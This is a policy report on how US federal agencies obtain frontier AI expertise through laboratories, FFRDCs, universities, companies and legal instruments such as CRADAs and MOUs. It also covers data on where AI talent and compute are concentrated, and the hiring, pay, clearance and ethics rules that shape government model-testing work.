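# Federal AI Research and Outside Expertise: Government Laboratories, Universities and Companies

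## Federal laboratories, universities, companies and the ways they work together

Federal AI research in the United States takes place in laboratories that agencies run with their own employees, laboratories that contractors run for the government, universities with federal grants, and companies that sell to agencies or cooperate with them. Much of this system dates from the Second World War, when the government needed scientists and the civil service had trouble hiring and keeping them. AI strains this arrangement in an unusual way because private companies built the most capable AI systems and keep much of what they learned to themselves.

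Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) could help an attacker break into a power company's network. The engineers who understand the model best work for its developer, and the machines that run it belong to the developer or a cloud company. The model is private property, and before its release nobody outside can query it without permission. The agency has a public duty and perhaps some classified knowledge of how such attacks work.

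President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations, and allows developers to volunteer new models for a 30-day government examination before other trusted partners receive them. The order does not settle what resources the technical work needs or which organisations should do each part of it.

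### Kinds of federal research body

In the simplest arrangement, an agency runs the laboratory itself. The Commerce Department, for example, runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose federal employees work on measurement and technical standards. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run nearly all of them. At Los Alamos, which the government founded to develop the atomic bomb, the government owns the site and sets the mission while a contractor employs the scientists. The laboratory spent $4.1 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*.

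Los Alamos is legally one of the federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are private or university-run bodies that work mainly for a government sponsor. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counted 41 centers and 12 sponsoring agencies. The Energy Department sponsors 16 and the Defense Department sponsors 10. Some centers do no laboratory work and instead supply policy analysis or systems engineering. Another well-known center is Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the Defense Department.

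An FFRDC may see sensitive government data and suppliers' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor would not. Its contracts last up to five years, and the sponsor can renew them repeatedly (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same one since 1964). It is also exempt from many federal restrictions on pay and hiring. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest, disclose its activities to its sponsor, and refrain from using its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. The federal government funded 98.4% of FFRDCs' research spending in fiscal 2025, while businesses supplied only $257 million of the $31.8 billion total. Companies therefore have little financial influence over FFRDCs as a group, though the sponsoring agencies have a great deal.

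Gallo also describes University Affiliated Research Centers, which are closely related to FFRDCs. The Defense Department sponsors 15 of them. Their mission must include education, and they have more freedom than FFRDCs to compete for outside work.

Other agencies mainly fund research done by others. The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports university science, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays outside teams to try to develop new military technologies. The division is not strict, because NSF also sponsors five federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs).

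### The parts of AI expertise

"AI expertise" covers at least four things, and an agency can have some without the others. The first is people with practical knowledge of how to train, test, secure and study frontier models, much of which is unpublished. The second is compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model. The third is access to the models. Sending questions to a model over the internet is a much weaker form of access than running a copy on one's own machines or learning how the developer trained it. The fourth is knowledge of the subject the model will be used for, such as nuclear physics, the chemistry of toxins or the contents of a classified archive.

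Government and industry have different mixes of technical resources and expertise. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes putting the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories share. OpenAI contributed the models and its experience building them, while the laboratories provided the supercomputer and scientists who know the weapons work.

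The separation matters when an agency decides what to buy or borrow. A subscription to a commercial model gives the agency access but very little knowledge of how the developer made the model. A new supercomputer is of limited use for studying frontier models if no developer will let its model run there. A skilled team with full access can still misjudge a biological danger if it has no biologist.

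### The legal instruments

Agencies obtain these things from outsiders under a few legal instruments. The important differences are who may sign, whether federal money changes hands, and who keeps the results.

A grant is money, or something else of value, that an agency gives a university or other recipient to support work with a public purpose. Under the U.S. Code's *Using procurement contracts* and the two sections after it, an agency uses a grant when it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work, and a cooperative agreement when it does. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, nonprofits and small businesses take title to the inventions they make with the money.

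Under a procurement contract, an agency pays a company, university or other supplier for goods or services that the government itself will use. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) explains that the agency must hold full and open competition unless the law provides an exception. Rights in inventions, data and software depend on the Bayh-Dole Act and the terms of the contract.

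An other transaction agreement is also a legally binding contract, but it is exempt from most procurement rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*. Only agencies with specific authority from Congress may sign one. Within the Defense Department, DARPA received that authority first, in 1989, and the whole department now has it. The agency pays, and the two sides negotiate the rest from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper". They also negotiate who owns the results, because Bayh-Dole does not apply, as the law firm PilieroMazza notes.

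The Defense Department's prototype and production agreements of this type grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the agreements' flexibility may attract firms that would otherwise avoid government work, but can also weaken oversight of costs. For ten of the 18 weapon systems in GAO's sample, the plan was to return to standard contracts for production. The department did not know how many of its prototype agreements had led to production.

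The U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* section lets any agency head offer a prize, which pays for success instead of effort. Cash prizes can go only to US citizens, permanent residents, or entities that are incorporated and have their main place of business in the country. The government gains no rights in a contestant's intellectual property without written consent, though it may negotiate a licence.

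A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Under the U.S. Code, an agency may authorize the director of a laboratory it runs to sign CRADAs, while a contractor-run laboratory generally needs agency approval for each agreement. The federal side can contribute staff, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but not money; the partner can contribute any of these and money. The partner can keep inventions made solely by its own employees, normally in exchange for giving the government a free licence. It also has the option of an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, to inventions that laboratory employees make under the agreement.

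The confidentiality terms may matter more to an AI company than the patents. The laboratory must not disclose a partner's trade secrets, and commercially sensitive results from the joint work can be withheld from the public for up to five years, or longer in special cases. Under a CRADA described in NIST's *Announcement* (2026), CAISI and the nonprofit OpenMined are studying how to test an AI system when the model, the data or the test questions must remain confidential. NIST also uses CRADAs to admit members to its AI Consortium, which began with more than 280 organisations.

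A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is weaker than any of these. It records an intention to cooperate, usually without binding duties or funds, and typically leaves the results to later agreements. OpenAI's MOU with the Energy Department provides for sharing information and discussing possible follow-on agreements. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google and Nvidia among the other signatories. MOUs can still give the government important access. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced in August 2024 that CAISI's predecessor would receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI through MOUs. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described these MOUs as not legally binding.

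The last instrument, an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), lends an employee to or from a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The assignee, the home organisation and the agency all sign the agreement, according to the USGS's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Mobility Program Guidance*, and the agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. Nothing in the arrangement keeps the assignee's expertise in government afterwards. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* page tells agencies not to offer assignees permanent appointments, and an outside assignee's agreement should guarantee the old job or a comparable one.

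Universities, state and local governments, tribal governments, FFRDCs and certain nonprofits can lend staff in this way, but ordinary companies cannot. This is a problem for AI because it excludes engineers employed by commercial frontier developers. Students in research or teaching assistant posts are also ineligible.

All seven of these instruments depend on consent. An agency can offer money, facilities, secrecy or prestige, but none of the instruments lets it force a developer to hand over a model.

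### Build, partner or fund

There are three broad views about how the government should get the expertise it needs, and most agencies in practice mix them.

The main argument for building expertise inside government is that officials who decide whether a model is dangerous, or worth buying, should be able to test it themselves rather than rely on people with a stake in the answer. Staff who stay also remember what went wrong last time. But federal pay limits and hiring delays make experts hard to recruit, and their skills are hard to keep current when the newest methods are inside companies.

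Those who prefer partnership start from where the models and machines already are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies a version of this argument to Executive Order 14409. The Federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold, and decides which models meet it. It proposes using FFRDCs, including Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while the federal government keeps the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on developers for funding. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

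The proposal addresses concerns about company influence better than concerns about the National Security Agency. All the centres it names work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the agency. Partnerships with developers have the opposite weakness. They bring the agency closest to the models but leave developers free to set terms or withdraw.

The third view is that government should fund outside researchers and stay small. An agency that pays teams for a few years at a time can change direction when the field does, and it can support several rival approaches without employing anyone permanently. But much of the practical skill stays with the outside teams, and the agency still needs someone who can judge whether a proposal is good or just fashionable.

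### Absorptive capacity

That last requirement is an example of a general idea from research on companies. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) uses the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. The paper argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. One of its examples from psychology is that students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal. In the same way, a firm that does its own research produces new findings and also gets better at understanding other people's research.

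Cohen and Levinthal argue that an organisation can buy this ability only to a limited extent by hiring experts or consultants. The expert must also know the organisation's particular needs and routines, which nobody has fully written down and which people learn by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite earlier findings that new technical staff take considerable time to become integrated. They also warn of "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may miss the signs that the field has become important, and each year of neglect makes catching up more expensive.

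The theory is about firms, and some of it does not apply to government. A federal agency has no profits to lose by falling behind, so the theory's explanation of why firms invest in research does not fit it well. The explanation of learning fits better, and federal rules already include a modest form of it. Gallo notes that an agency that wants to establish an FFRDC must have the expertise to review the centre's performance.

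If the idea does apply, agencies in all three positions need some expertise of their own. An agency that partners with a developer needs people who can tell whether a test result means what the developer thinks it means, and an agency that only funds research needs people who can judge the work. It is harder to say how many such people an agency needs. Cohen and Levinthal accepted that a few "gatekeepers" can follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues, provided the colleagues know enough to follow the translation. They thought this could fail when technical change is rapid and uncertain, because nobody can predict which part of the organisation will need a given piece of knowledge. By that reasoning, one expert office in a large department is not enough for AI, and the staff elsewhere who buy, use and regulate the models need some of the same background.

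## Where frontier AI expertise is found

Companies make nearly all the AI models that attract wide attention, and they hire most new AI PhDs. Universities write most of the published research. Very few new AI PhDs go into government, and no US federal laboratory is among the leading producers of models. Nobody can count expertise directly, so these findings rest on counts of models, papers, graduates and computer chips, which usually go with it. Each count leaves out part of what people in and around government know.

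### Models

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* is an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its count of models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of "notable" models. Epoch chooses these by hand, for reasons such as an advance on the state of the art, historical importance or a high number of citations.

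The database lists 102 notable models for 2025. Companies made 93 on their own and five with universities. Universities alone made two, and other organisations made the remaining two. An earlier edition of the Index listed 87 models from industry and eight from everyone else.

The American total also changed between the editions, so it appears as 50 in some places and 59 in others. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the earlier edition, used the database as of February 12, 2026, and counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. The revised edition used the database as of April 22 and counted 59 and 35. Epoch keeps adding models from past years, so 59 is more complete but may not be final. Industry's share fell only slightly, from 91.6% to 91.2%.

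A few companies dominate even within industry. OpenAI released 20 of the 2025 models, Google 14 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The 20 organisations in the Index's chart for that year include one American university, the University of Illinois, and no US government laboratory.

A notable model is not necessarily a frontier model. The database can include a small model because many researchers cite it, and it probably omits powerful models that their owners keep secret. The count also gives every model the same weight, whatever it cost to train, and does not measure how many people know how to build one.

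The Index's figures on disclosure are better evidence of who holds the practical knowledge. Developers released 81 of the 102 models without their training code, and made that code open source for only four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as were released without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their largest models. Developers most often provided access through an application programming interface (API), as they did for 47 models. An API lets outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's machines but reveals little about its training.

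### Published research

The ranking by number of publications is very different. Stanford HAI found about 258,000 English-language AI publications in computer science for 2024. Of those with known author affiliations, universities produced 68.1%, government institutions 12.4% and industry 11.5%.

By that measure, governments are slightly ahead of companies worldwide. China raises the global average for governments, because government institutions produce 25.1% of its AI publications. In the United States, companies write about a quarter of the papers, roughly twice their share worldwide.

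Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, while their share of notable models grew. Companies may now be keeping their best work private, which would fit the decline in disclosure. The drop could also have other causes, since the Index counts papers that companies write with universities separately and recent papers have had little time to gather citations. Still, a count of papers probably understates what companies know.

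### New PhDs

For several years, the usual evidence of a "brain drain" from universities was the share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into industry rather than academia. According to Stanford HAI, 40.9% of 2011 graduates went into industry and 41.6% into academia. In 2022, 70.7% went into industry and 20.0% into academia, as HPCwire's *Exciting Updates From Stanford HAI’s Seventh Annual AI Index Report* (2024) recounted.

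*Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) cites this rise to argue that the federal government should pay for more AI research and shared computing. It warns that the movement to industry could weaken the training of the next generation. The paper comes from the Computing Research Association, and many computing researchers would benefit from the spending it recommends.

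In the 2026 Index, Stanford HAI's *Education* (2026) reports that industry's share of new AI PhDs fell from a peak of 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. The 2022 figure is higher than the older 70.7% for the same year because the two use different denominators. University departments reported that 280 new AI PhDs entered industry in 2022, which is 77% of the 362 who went into industry, academia or government. The older figure appears to divide the same 280 by about 396, a total that also includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. On that wider basis, industry's share in 2024 was 62.75%.

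Comparing the old 71% with the new 65% therefore understates the change. When the denominators match, industry's share fell by about eight percentage points on the wider basis and 12 on the narrower one.

The table compares the AI figures with a separate series for all computing PhDs.

| Year | New AI PhDs entering industry / academia / government | Industry's share of those three sectors | Industry's share of all known AI outcomes | Industry's share for all computing PhDs, same departments each year |
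|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 280 / 79 / 3 | 77% | 71% | 63% |
| 2023 | 278 / 103 / 7 | 72% | – | 60% |
| 2024 | 288 / 145 / 9 | 65% | 63% | 55% |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 61% |

Industry's share of new AI PhDs fell because the number of graduates grew by 22% in two years and most of the additional ones went to universities. Companies did not hire fewer of them. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the idea of an exodus from academia.

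The conclusion depends on a voluntary survey of departments. According to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, participation fell from 61% of invited departments and schools in 2022 to 50% in 2024. An apparent change in where graduates go can therefore result from a change in which departments respond. The numbers are also small enough that a few large departments can affect the results. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) reports that the survey's response rate among US institutions has averaged 73% over the years, compared with more than 90% for a federal survey of the graduates themselves.

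The Computing Research Association now bases its trends on 63 departments and schools that answered every year from 2020 to 2025. These trends cover all computing PhDs from US institutions, not only those in AI. Industry's share in this group fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. The turn towards academia was probably real, since it appears in this fixed group too, but it may already be over.

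Industry's share is similar under a broader definition of an AI PhD. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) counted 4,854 "AI-relevant" PhDs in mathematics and computer science from US universities, more than ten times the number in the Index's series. It reported that 70% of AI-relevant PhDs took private-sector jobs in 2023.

Only a small share of new PhDs go into government. Among new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, the share rose from 0.7% (two people) in 2021 to 2% (nine people) in 2024. Among all computing PhDs from US institutions in 2025, 44 of the 1,515 with known jobs, or 2.9%, went into government. Departments did not know what had happened to another 578. It is unclear how graduates who join contractor-run laboratories such as Los Alamos are counted in the AI figures.

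These surveys record only the first jobs of new PhDs, so they miss professors who later leave for companies and engineers who never earned a doctorate. The second group is large, since only 42% of the people in the United States whom the Index identifies as AI authors and inventors have a PhD. New graduates have also seldom trained a frontier model. People mostly learn to do that at the companies that build them, so the hiring figures show who gets the chance to learn.

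### Migration and pay

The United States had 220,520 AI authors and inventors in 2025, the most of any country in the Index's data, and India was second with 50,460. The data come from the data provider Zeki and leave out people working in China.

The United States was still gaining AI researchers through migration in 2025, but far fewer than at the 2022 peak. Net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures, fell from 324.6 to 26.0 over that period on a 12-month rolling average. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that moves to the country by AI scholars have fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year, but these percentages are based on net flow. Fewer people may have arrived, more may have left, or both. The yearly flow is small compared with the number of researchers already in the country, so a few weak years would not quickly change the American lead.

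US universities depend heavily on foreign students for future researchers. Nonresidents earned 55% of US PhDs in AI software fields in 2024. Stanford HAI expects their number to decline because the federal government has revoked student visas and discouraged international enrolment. A decline would affect companies and universities first, since many of these graduates could not take federal jobs that require citizenship.

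Pay probably explains part of the distribution, but there is less evidence about it. Fortune reported that AI companies were offering new PhDs very large pay packages. The Taulbee survey collects university faculty salaries but not what companies or agencies pay people with the same training, so it cannot show how much pay a researcher gives up by choosing a university or a federal agency over a company.

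### Compute

Stanford HAI estimates that by the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had the computing capacity of 17.1 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 processors. Capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The estimate draws on revenue data, financial disclosures and analysts' reports, so the trend is more reliable than the exact amount.

It also sorts the chips by designer. Nvidia designed more than 60% of the total, and Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest. The estimate counts chips in national laboratories and company data centres together, so it cannot be split into public and private shares. The total includes the Energy Department's new supercomputers and the machines available through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), but does not list them separately.

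Indirect evidence still suggests that private companies have a large lead. Industry trained the notable models that used the most compute. Taufer and colleagues add that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control more than two-thirds of the world cloud market, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost over $100 million to develop. Cloud market share is only a rough guide to who owns AI supercomputers, though, because cloud companies also do a great deal of ordinary business computing.

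Most published AI research needs far less computing power. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 34,828 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. A keyword search of their titles and abstracts found 5,889 papers on foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, an AI model, to extract each senior author's institution, the funding, and the number and type of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

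The survey showed that papers are a poor record of the computing used. Authors could give a GPU count for 288 of the 312 papers. Human readers found one in the text of only 172, and GPT-4o mini found one in 116. Where the team could compare the two counts, 46.4% of authors reported more GPUs than their papers listed. Some of the difference may come from experiments the authors left out.

Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more than the rest. Papers about pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, used significantly more GPUs than the others but made up only 13.3% of the total. Nearly half of the papers dealt with inference, which means running an already trained model. In the study's wider set of 6,517 papers, which appears to include rejected and withdrawn ones, universities led 4,851 and companies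 1,425, though Google and Microsoft each produced more than any single university. GPU use did not differ significantly between the academic and industrial papers.

The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations. Total processing speed, which also reflects how fast the chips are, had a stronger correlation, and companies dominated the top of that range. Hao and colleagues also found that papers rejected by or withdrawn from one conference, ICLR, used less compute on average than accepted papers, but the two distributions were very similar. The study cannot show that extra compute makes research better, because rich institutions also tend to have larger teams and better-known researchers.

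Its results apply to work that people chose to publish. Four GPUs are enough for a typical conference paper, while training the largest models in the Index's data, such as xAI's Grok 3, drew more than 100 million watts. A lack of compute is a barrier mainly for researchers who want to train a frontier model or study the training process at full scale.

### Does the federal government lack AI expertise?

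The counts support the narrow claim that the US government has little visible experience training frontier models. They are weak evidence that it lacks AI expertise more broadly, because they omit several kinds of knowledge that agencies have or can obtain.

Classified work is the hardest to assess because researchers cannot publicly cite a secret model and its developers cannot describe it at a conference. Government staff or contractors may have adapted existing models to classified data, and these statistics would not show it. A secret program to train frontier models is less likely, since it would need a huge number of chips and an electricity supply that would be hard to conceal.

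Experience with scientific computing is another omission. Specialists at the national laboratories run large simulations across thousands of processors and deal with the failures that occur at that scale. Some of this skill carries over to training AI models. But the laboratories would still have to learn other parts of the work, such as choosing training data and correcting a model's behaviour, and companies publish little about how they do either.

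Agencies also employ people who know the subjects that make some AI models dangerous or useful. The counts leave out a federal virologist who has never trained a model, and a physicist with decades of nuclear weapons experience. Such knowledge can help in building models as well as judging them. Stanford HAI reports that most foundation models for science, unlike general-purpose models, come from collaborations between sectors. Some of the best scientific models are small. MSAPairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), beat the previous leading methods on a standard test. A genomics model with 200 million parameters outperformed one nearly 200 times larger. In some parts of biology, understanding the problem well may partly make up for a shortage of compute.

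The model count also excludes university research on safety and interpretability, which examines how models work internally. The study of conference papers has categories for security and explainable AI, but it placed 86.4% of papers under language processing, which could easily include papers on the safety of language models. The study therefore gives little idea of how much safety research universities do.

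Agencies can pay for such research without hiring the people who do it. Taufer and colleagues give the example of Andrew Barto, who was named in 2025 as a joint winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. National Science Foundation grants supported his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Major AI developers now depend on this method. Public money is also common in newer work, with government support behind 85.5% of the foundation-model papers that named a type of funder. These papers come from many countries, and most foundation-model papers name no funder, so the true share could be much lower.

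None of this replaces technical staff inside government. An agency with excellent biologists still needs someone who can tell whether a model failed a biology test because it lacked the knowledge or because the testers prompted it poorly. Nine new AI PhDs a year across governments in two countries is very few for this work, even if agencies also recruit experienced people and engineers without doctorates.

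### Which parts are concentrated

Practical knowledge of how to train frontier models is the most concentrated part of AI expertise. A few companies have it, and they publish less of it than they used to. They also control access to their own models, including the unreleased ones that an agency would most want to examine. The largest training runs use private machines, although the public share of total AI compute is uncertain.

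Knowledge of the fields where people use AI is spread much more widely than frontier AI expertise, among federal laboratories, universities, hospitals and companies of every kind. The general ability to do AI research is also much more widespread. Hundreds of universities publish on foundation models, usually with a handful of GPUs.

The ability to test and study models lies somewhere in between. Hao and colleagues found that researchers most often used Meta's Llama models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. A university or federal team that downloads the weights can examine a model's internal workings and retrain it to see what changes, neither of which is normally possible through an API. Outside researchers can therefore become expert at studying models in general while knowing much less about the commercial models that agencies buy or worry about.

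## Federal hiring, clearance and purchasing rules

An agency that wants its own expertise in frontier AI has to hire people from companies or universities and give them models to work with. Federal law closely regulates both steps to keep public jobs from going to political allies, protect secrets, and stop officials from favouring companies in which they have a stake. Complying with these rules takes months, and the models keep changing in the meantime.

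An engineer at an AI company who tests whether models can break into computer networks might want to do the same work for a federal agency.

### Creating the job and choosing someone

Before the engineer can apply, the agency has to create the job. Under an executive order of October 2025, a strategic hiring committee in each agency must approve every vacancy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). The agency then writes a job analysis listing the tasks and the skills they need. It uses standards from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, to set the job's title, occupational category and grade, which determines the pay. An agency can often reuse an old analysis for a common job, but it needs a new one for a job unlike any other it has. Few agencies are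 likely to have an analysis for a tester of frontier models.

The agency then advertises the job on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment website. OPM's 2025 hiring plan added four essay questions to applications for all but the most junior posts. One asks how the candidate would help advance the President's executive orders and policy priorities.

Open competition for federal jobs goes back to the Pendleton Act of 1883. Before that, most people got these jobs through political affiliation or personal connections. An agency could move faster today if its director hired a trusted former colleague from an AI company, but outsiders would have less reason to believe that person's assessment of the company's models. The essay question about presidential priorities fits poorly with the purpose of the 1883 law.

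Competitive hiring works only if the agency can recognise the best candidate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) reports that 90% of competitive job announcements open to the public relied solely on a self-rating questionnaire and a résumé review by personnel staff. Someone without technical training would struggle to tell from a résumé whether an applicant had trained a large model or had only written about one. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* sets a goal for agencies to test applicants' competence for every position by fiscal 2027, up from about 20% in fiscal 2024.

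The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal 2024, compared with OPM's target of 80. By the Federation's breakdown, candidates accepted an offer an average of 55 days after the manager's request and started work 46 days later. These averages cover the whole government, so they are a poor guide to how long it takes to hire an AI specialist.

### Pay

Most white-collar federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades with ten steps in each. The law caps their pay at the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate scale for senior political appointees. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) lists that rate as $197,200. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026) shows that an employee in the highest grade in the Dallas area reaches the cap at step eight, so the last two steps bring no raise.

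Agencies have a few ways to pay more. Senior scientific and professional posts pay up to $228,000, or $209,600 in agencies without a certified appraisal system for them, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026). Agencies can also use critical position pay for jobs that need exceptional expertise. In April 2026 OPM (2026) proposed a default maximum for these jobs of $253,100, the top level of the Executive Schedule, with more available if OPM's director approved it in writing. In *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), OPM director Scott Kupor announced that the final rule took effect on August 26, and he encouraged agencies to use it fully.

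The U.S. Code limits critical position pay to 800 jobs across the government at any time. That would be plenty for a small group of frontier AI testers, but they would compete for those jobs with doctors, scientists and other specialists. Even a salary of $253,100 is unlikely to match what a leading developer pays an experienced engineer. Britain's AI Security Institute has responded to the same problem by paying its technical staff more.

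### Citizenship and security clearance

A 1976 executive order generally restricts competitive federal jobs to US citizens and nationals. Many foreign students who earn AI doctorates in the United States are therefore ineligible for these jobs until they become citizens. Agencies can sometimes hire a noncitizen outside the competitive system when no qualified citizen is available.

If the job involves classified information, the engineer also needs a clearance, which is a formal decision that a person can be trusted with such information. Clearances are likely to matter more for AI testing after Executive Order 14409, because the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified. A tester without a clearance could measure a model's hacking ability but could not know whether the result crossed the threshold.

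The security clearance process has three phases. In the first, initiation, the candidate and the agency assemble the forms and fingerprints. Investigators then check the candidate's history. In the last, adjudication, an official decides whether to grant the clearance. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*, investigators look for things like conflicting allegiances to other countries and potential for blackmail. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test and a psychological or medical examination. Their process takes 9 to 12 months on average and can start only after a conditional job offer.

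These checks are useful in frontier AI because a tester might have access to both a developer's unreleased model and the government's secret methods for attacking such models, either of which a foreign intelligence service would value.

Published clearance times vary widely because they measure different things. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the vetting of federal workers and contractors, gives figures for the whole government in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The recruitment site ClearanceJobs reported figures for Defense Department contractors that officials presented in September 2026.

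| What the figure measures | Top Secret level, days | Secret level, days |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process, government-wide, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 148 | 85 |
| Investigation only, all cases, April to June 2026 | 82 | 57 |
| Whole process, Defense Department contractors, all cases, reported September 2026 | 243 | 197 |
| Preliminary decision to let someone start work, April to June 2026 | 24 | 11 |

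The Council's targets for the whole process are 75 days for a Top Secret clearance and 40 for a Secret clearance. Its Top Secret figure fell from 220 days in the summer of 2025 to 148 in early 2026, still almost twice the target. The contractor figure is higher partly because, unlike the Council's, it includes the slowest tenth of cases. For contractors seeking a Top Secret clearance, the investigation averaged 97 days and adjudication 126, so speeding up investigations alone would not be enough.

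GAO found that agencies missed their timeliness goals in nearly every phase, and that initial Top Secret clearances took longer and longer between fiscal 2022 and 2025. The older statistics should be read with caution because GAO also found errors in 36 of the 42 timeliness statistics it sampled from one quarter of fiscal 2024, according to Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*. GAO did not present the sample as representative, and agencies said they had corrected the calculation for later data.

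The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates, based on incomplete agency data, that about 80% of people being vetted can start work after a preliminary check, before the final decision. Our engineer might therefore begin unclassified tests within a month of starting the checks, though the classified part of the job could still be months away.

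Hiring is much faster for people who already hold a clearance. Within the Defense Department, accepting an existing clearance takes a day or two on average. Jones, who writes for a job board for cleared workers, sensibly advises employers with urgent vacancies to recruit people who already have one. But this favours staff from defence contractors over engineers from AI companies, who may never have needed a clearance.

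The delays also discourage applicants. The Performance Accountability Council itself says many otherwise qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of the vetting.

### Company shares

An engineer from a frontier developer probably owns shares or share options in the company. Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to participate personally and substantially in a government matter that affects their own financial interests. The ban also covers matters that affect the financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer, or any organisation with which the employee is negotiating or has arranged a job.

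If the engineer owns a large stake in a former employer and the agency wants that company's new model tested, the engineer could stay out of the test, seek a waiver or sell the shares. Most diversified funds and small holdings in public companies are exempt. An official who must sell can often defer the capital gains tax by putting the money into government bonds or a diversified fund.

An official can easily stay out of one company's business in a department with thousands of suppliers, but this is much harder in an office that tests models from a handful of developers, since a result for one company may also affect its rivals. Shares in a private company may be hard to sell, and employees usually lose unvested options when they leave, so a candidate who takes a government job may lose far more than the difference in salary.

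The reason for the law is especially clear in model testing. A tester who owned a large stake in one developer could profit by overlooking a danger in its model or exaggerating one in a competitor's. A criminal penalty gives outsiders some assurance that this has not happened. But the law does little about a tester who hopes for a company job later and has not yet discussed one with any company.

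Even a specialist who gets past all these obstacles may not stay long, as the removal of Collin Burns from CAISI showed.

### Faster appointments

An agency can use direct-hire authority when OPM agrees there is a critical need or a severe shortage of candidates. The agency still advertises the job, but it can appoint any qualified applicant without ranking all the applicants or applying veterans' preference, which gives eligible former service members an advantage. OPM authorised direct hiring for AI jobs in December 2023.

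Direct hiring shortens only the selection stage. The pay cap, the clearance requirement and Section 208 still apply. Many managers may not know about such options, since 26% of hiring managers were unaware of the hiring flexibilities available to them in fiscal 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Agencies can also hire through the excepted service, which covers jobs outside the normal competition. Separate laws give some agencies their own pay scales for these jobs. Agencies can also take on outside experts and consultants for temporary or part-time work. NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) lists rates from about $349 to $630 a day. The highest rate equals an annual salary of about $164,000, so a consultant from a frontier developer would probably take a large pay cut too.

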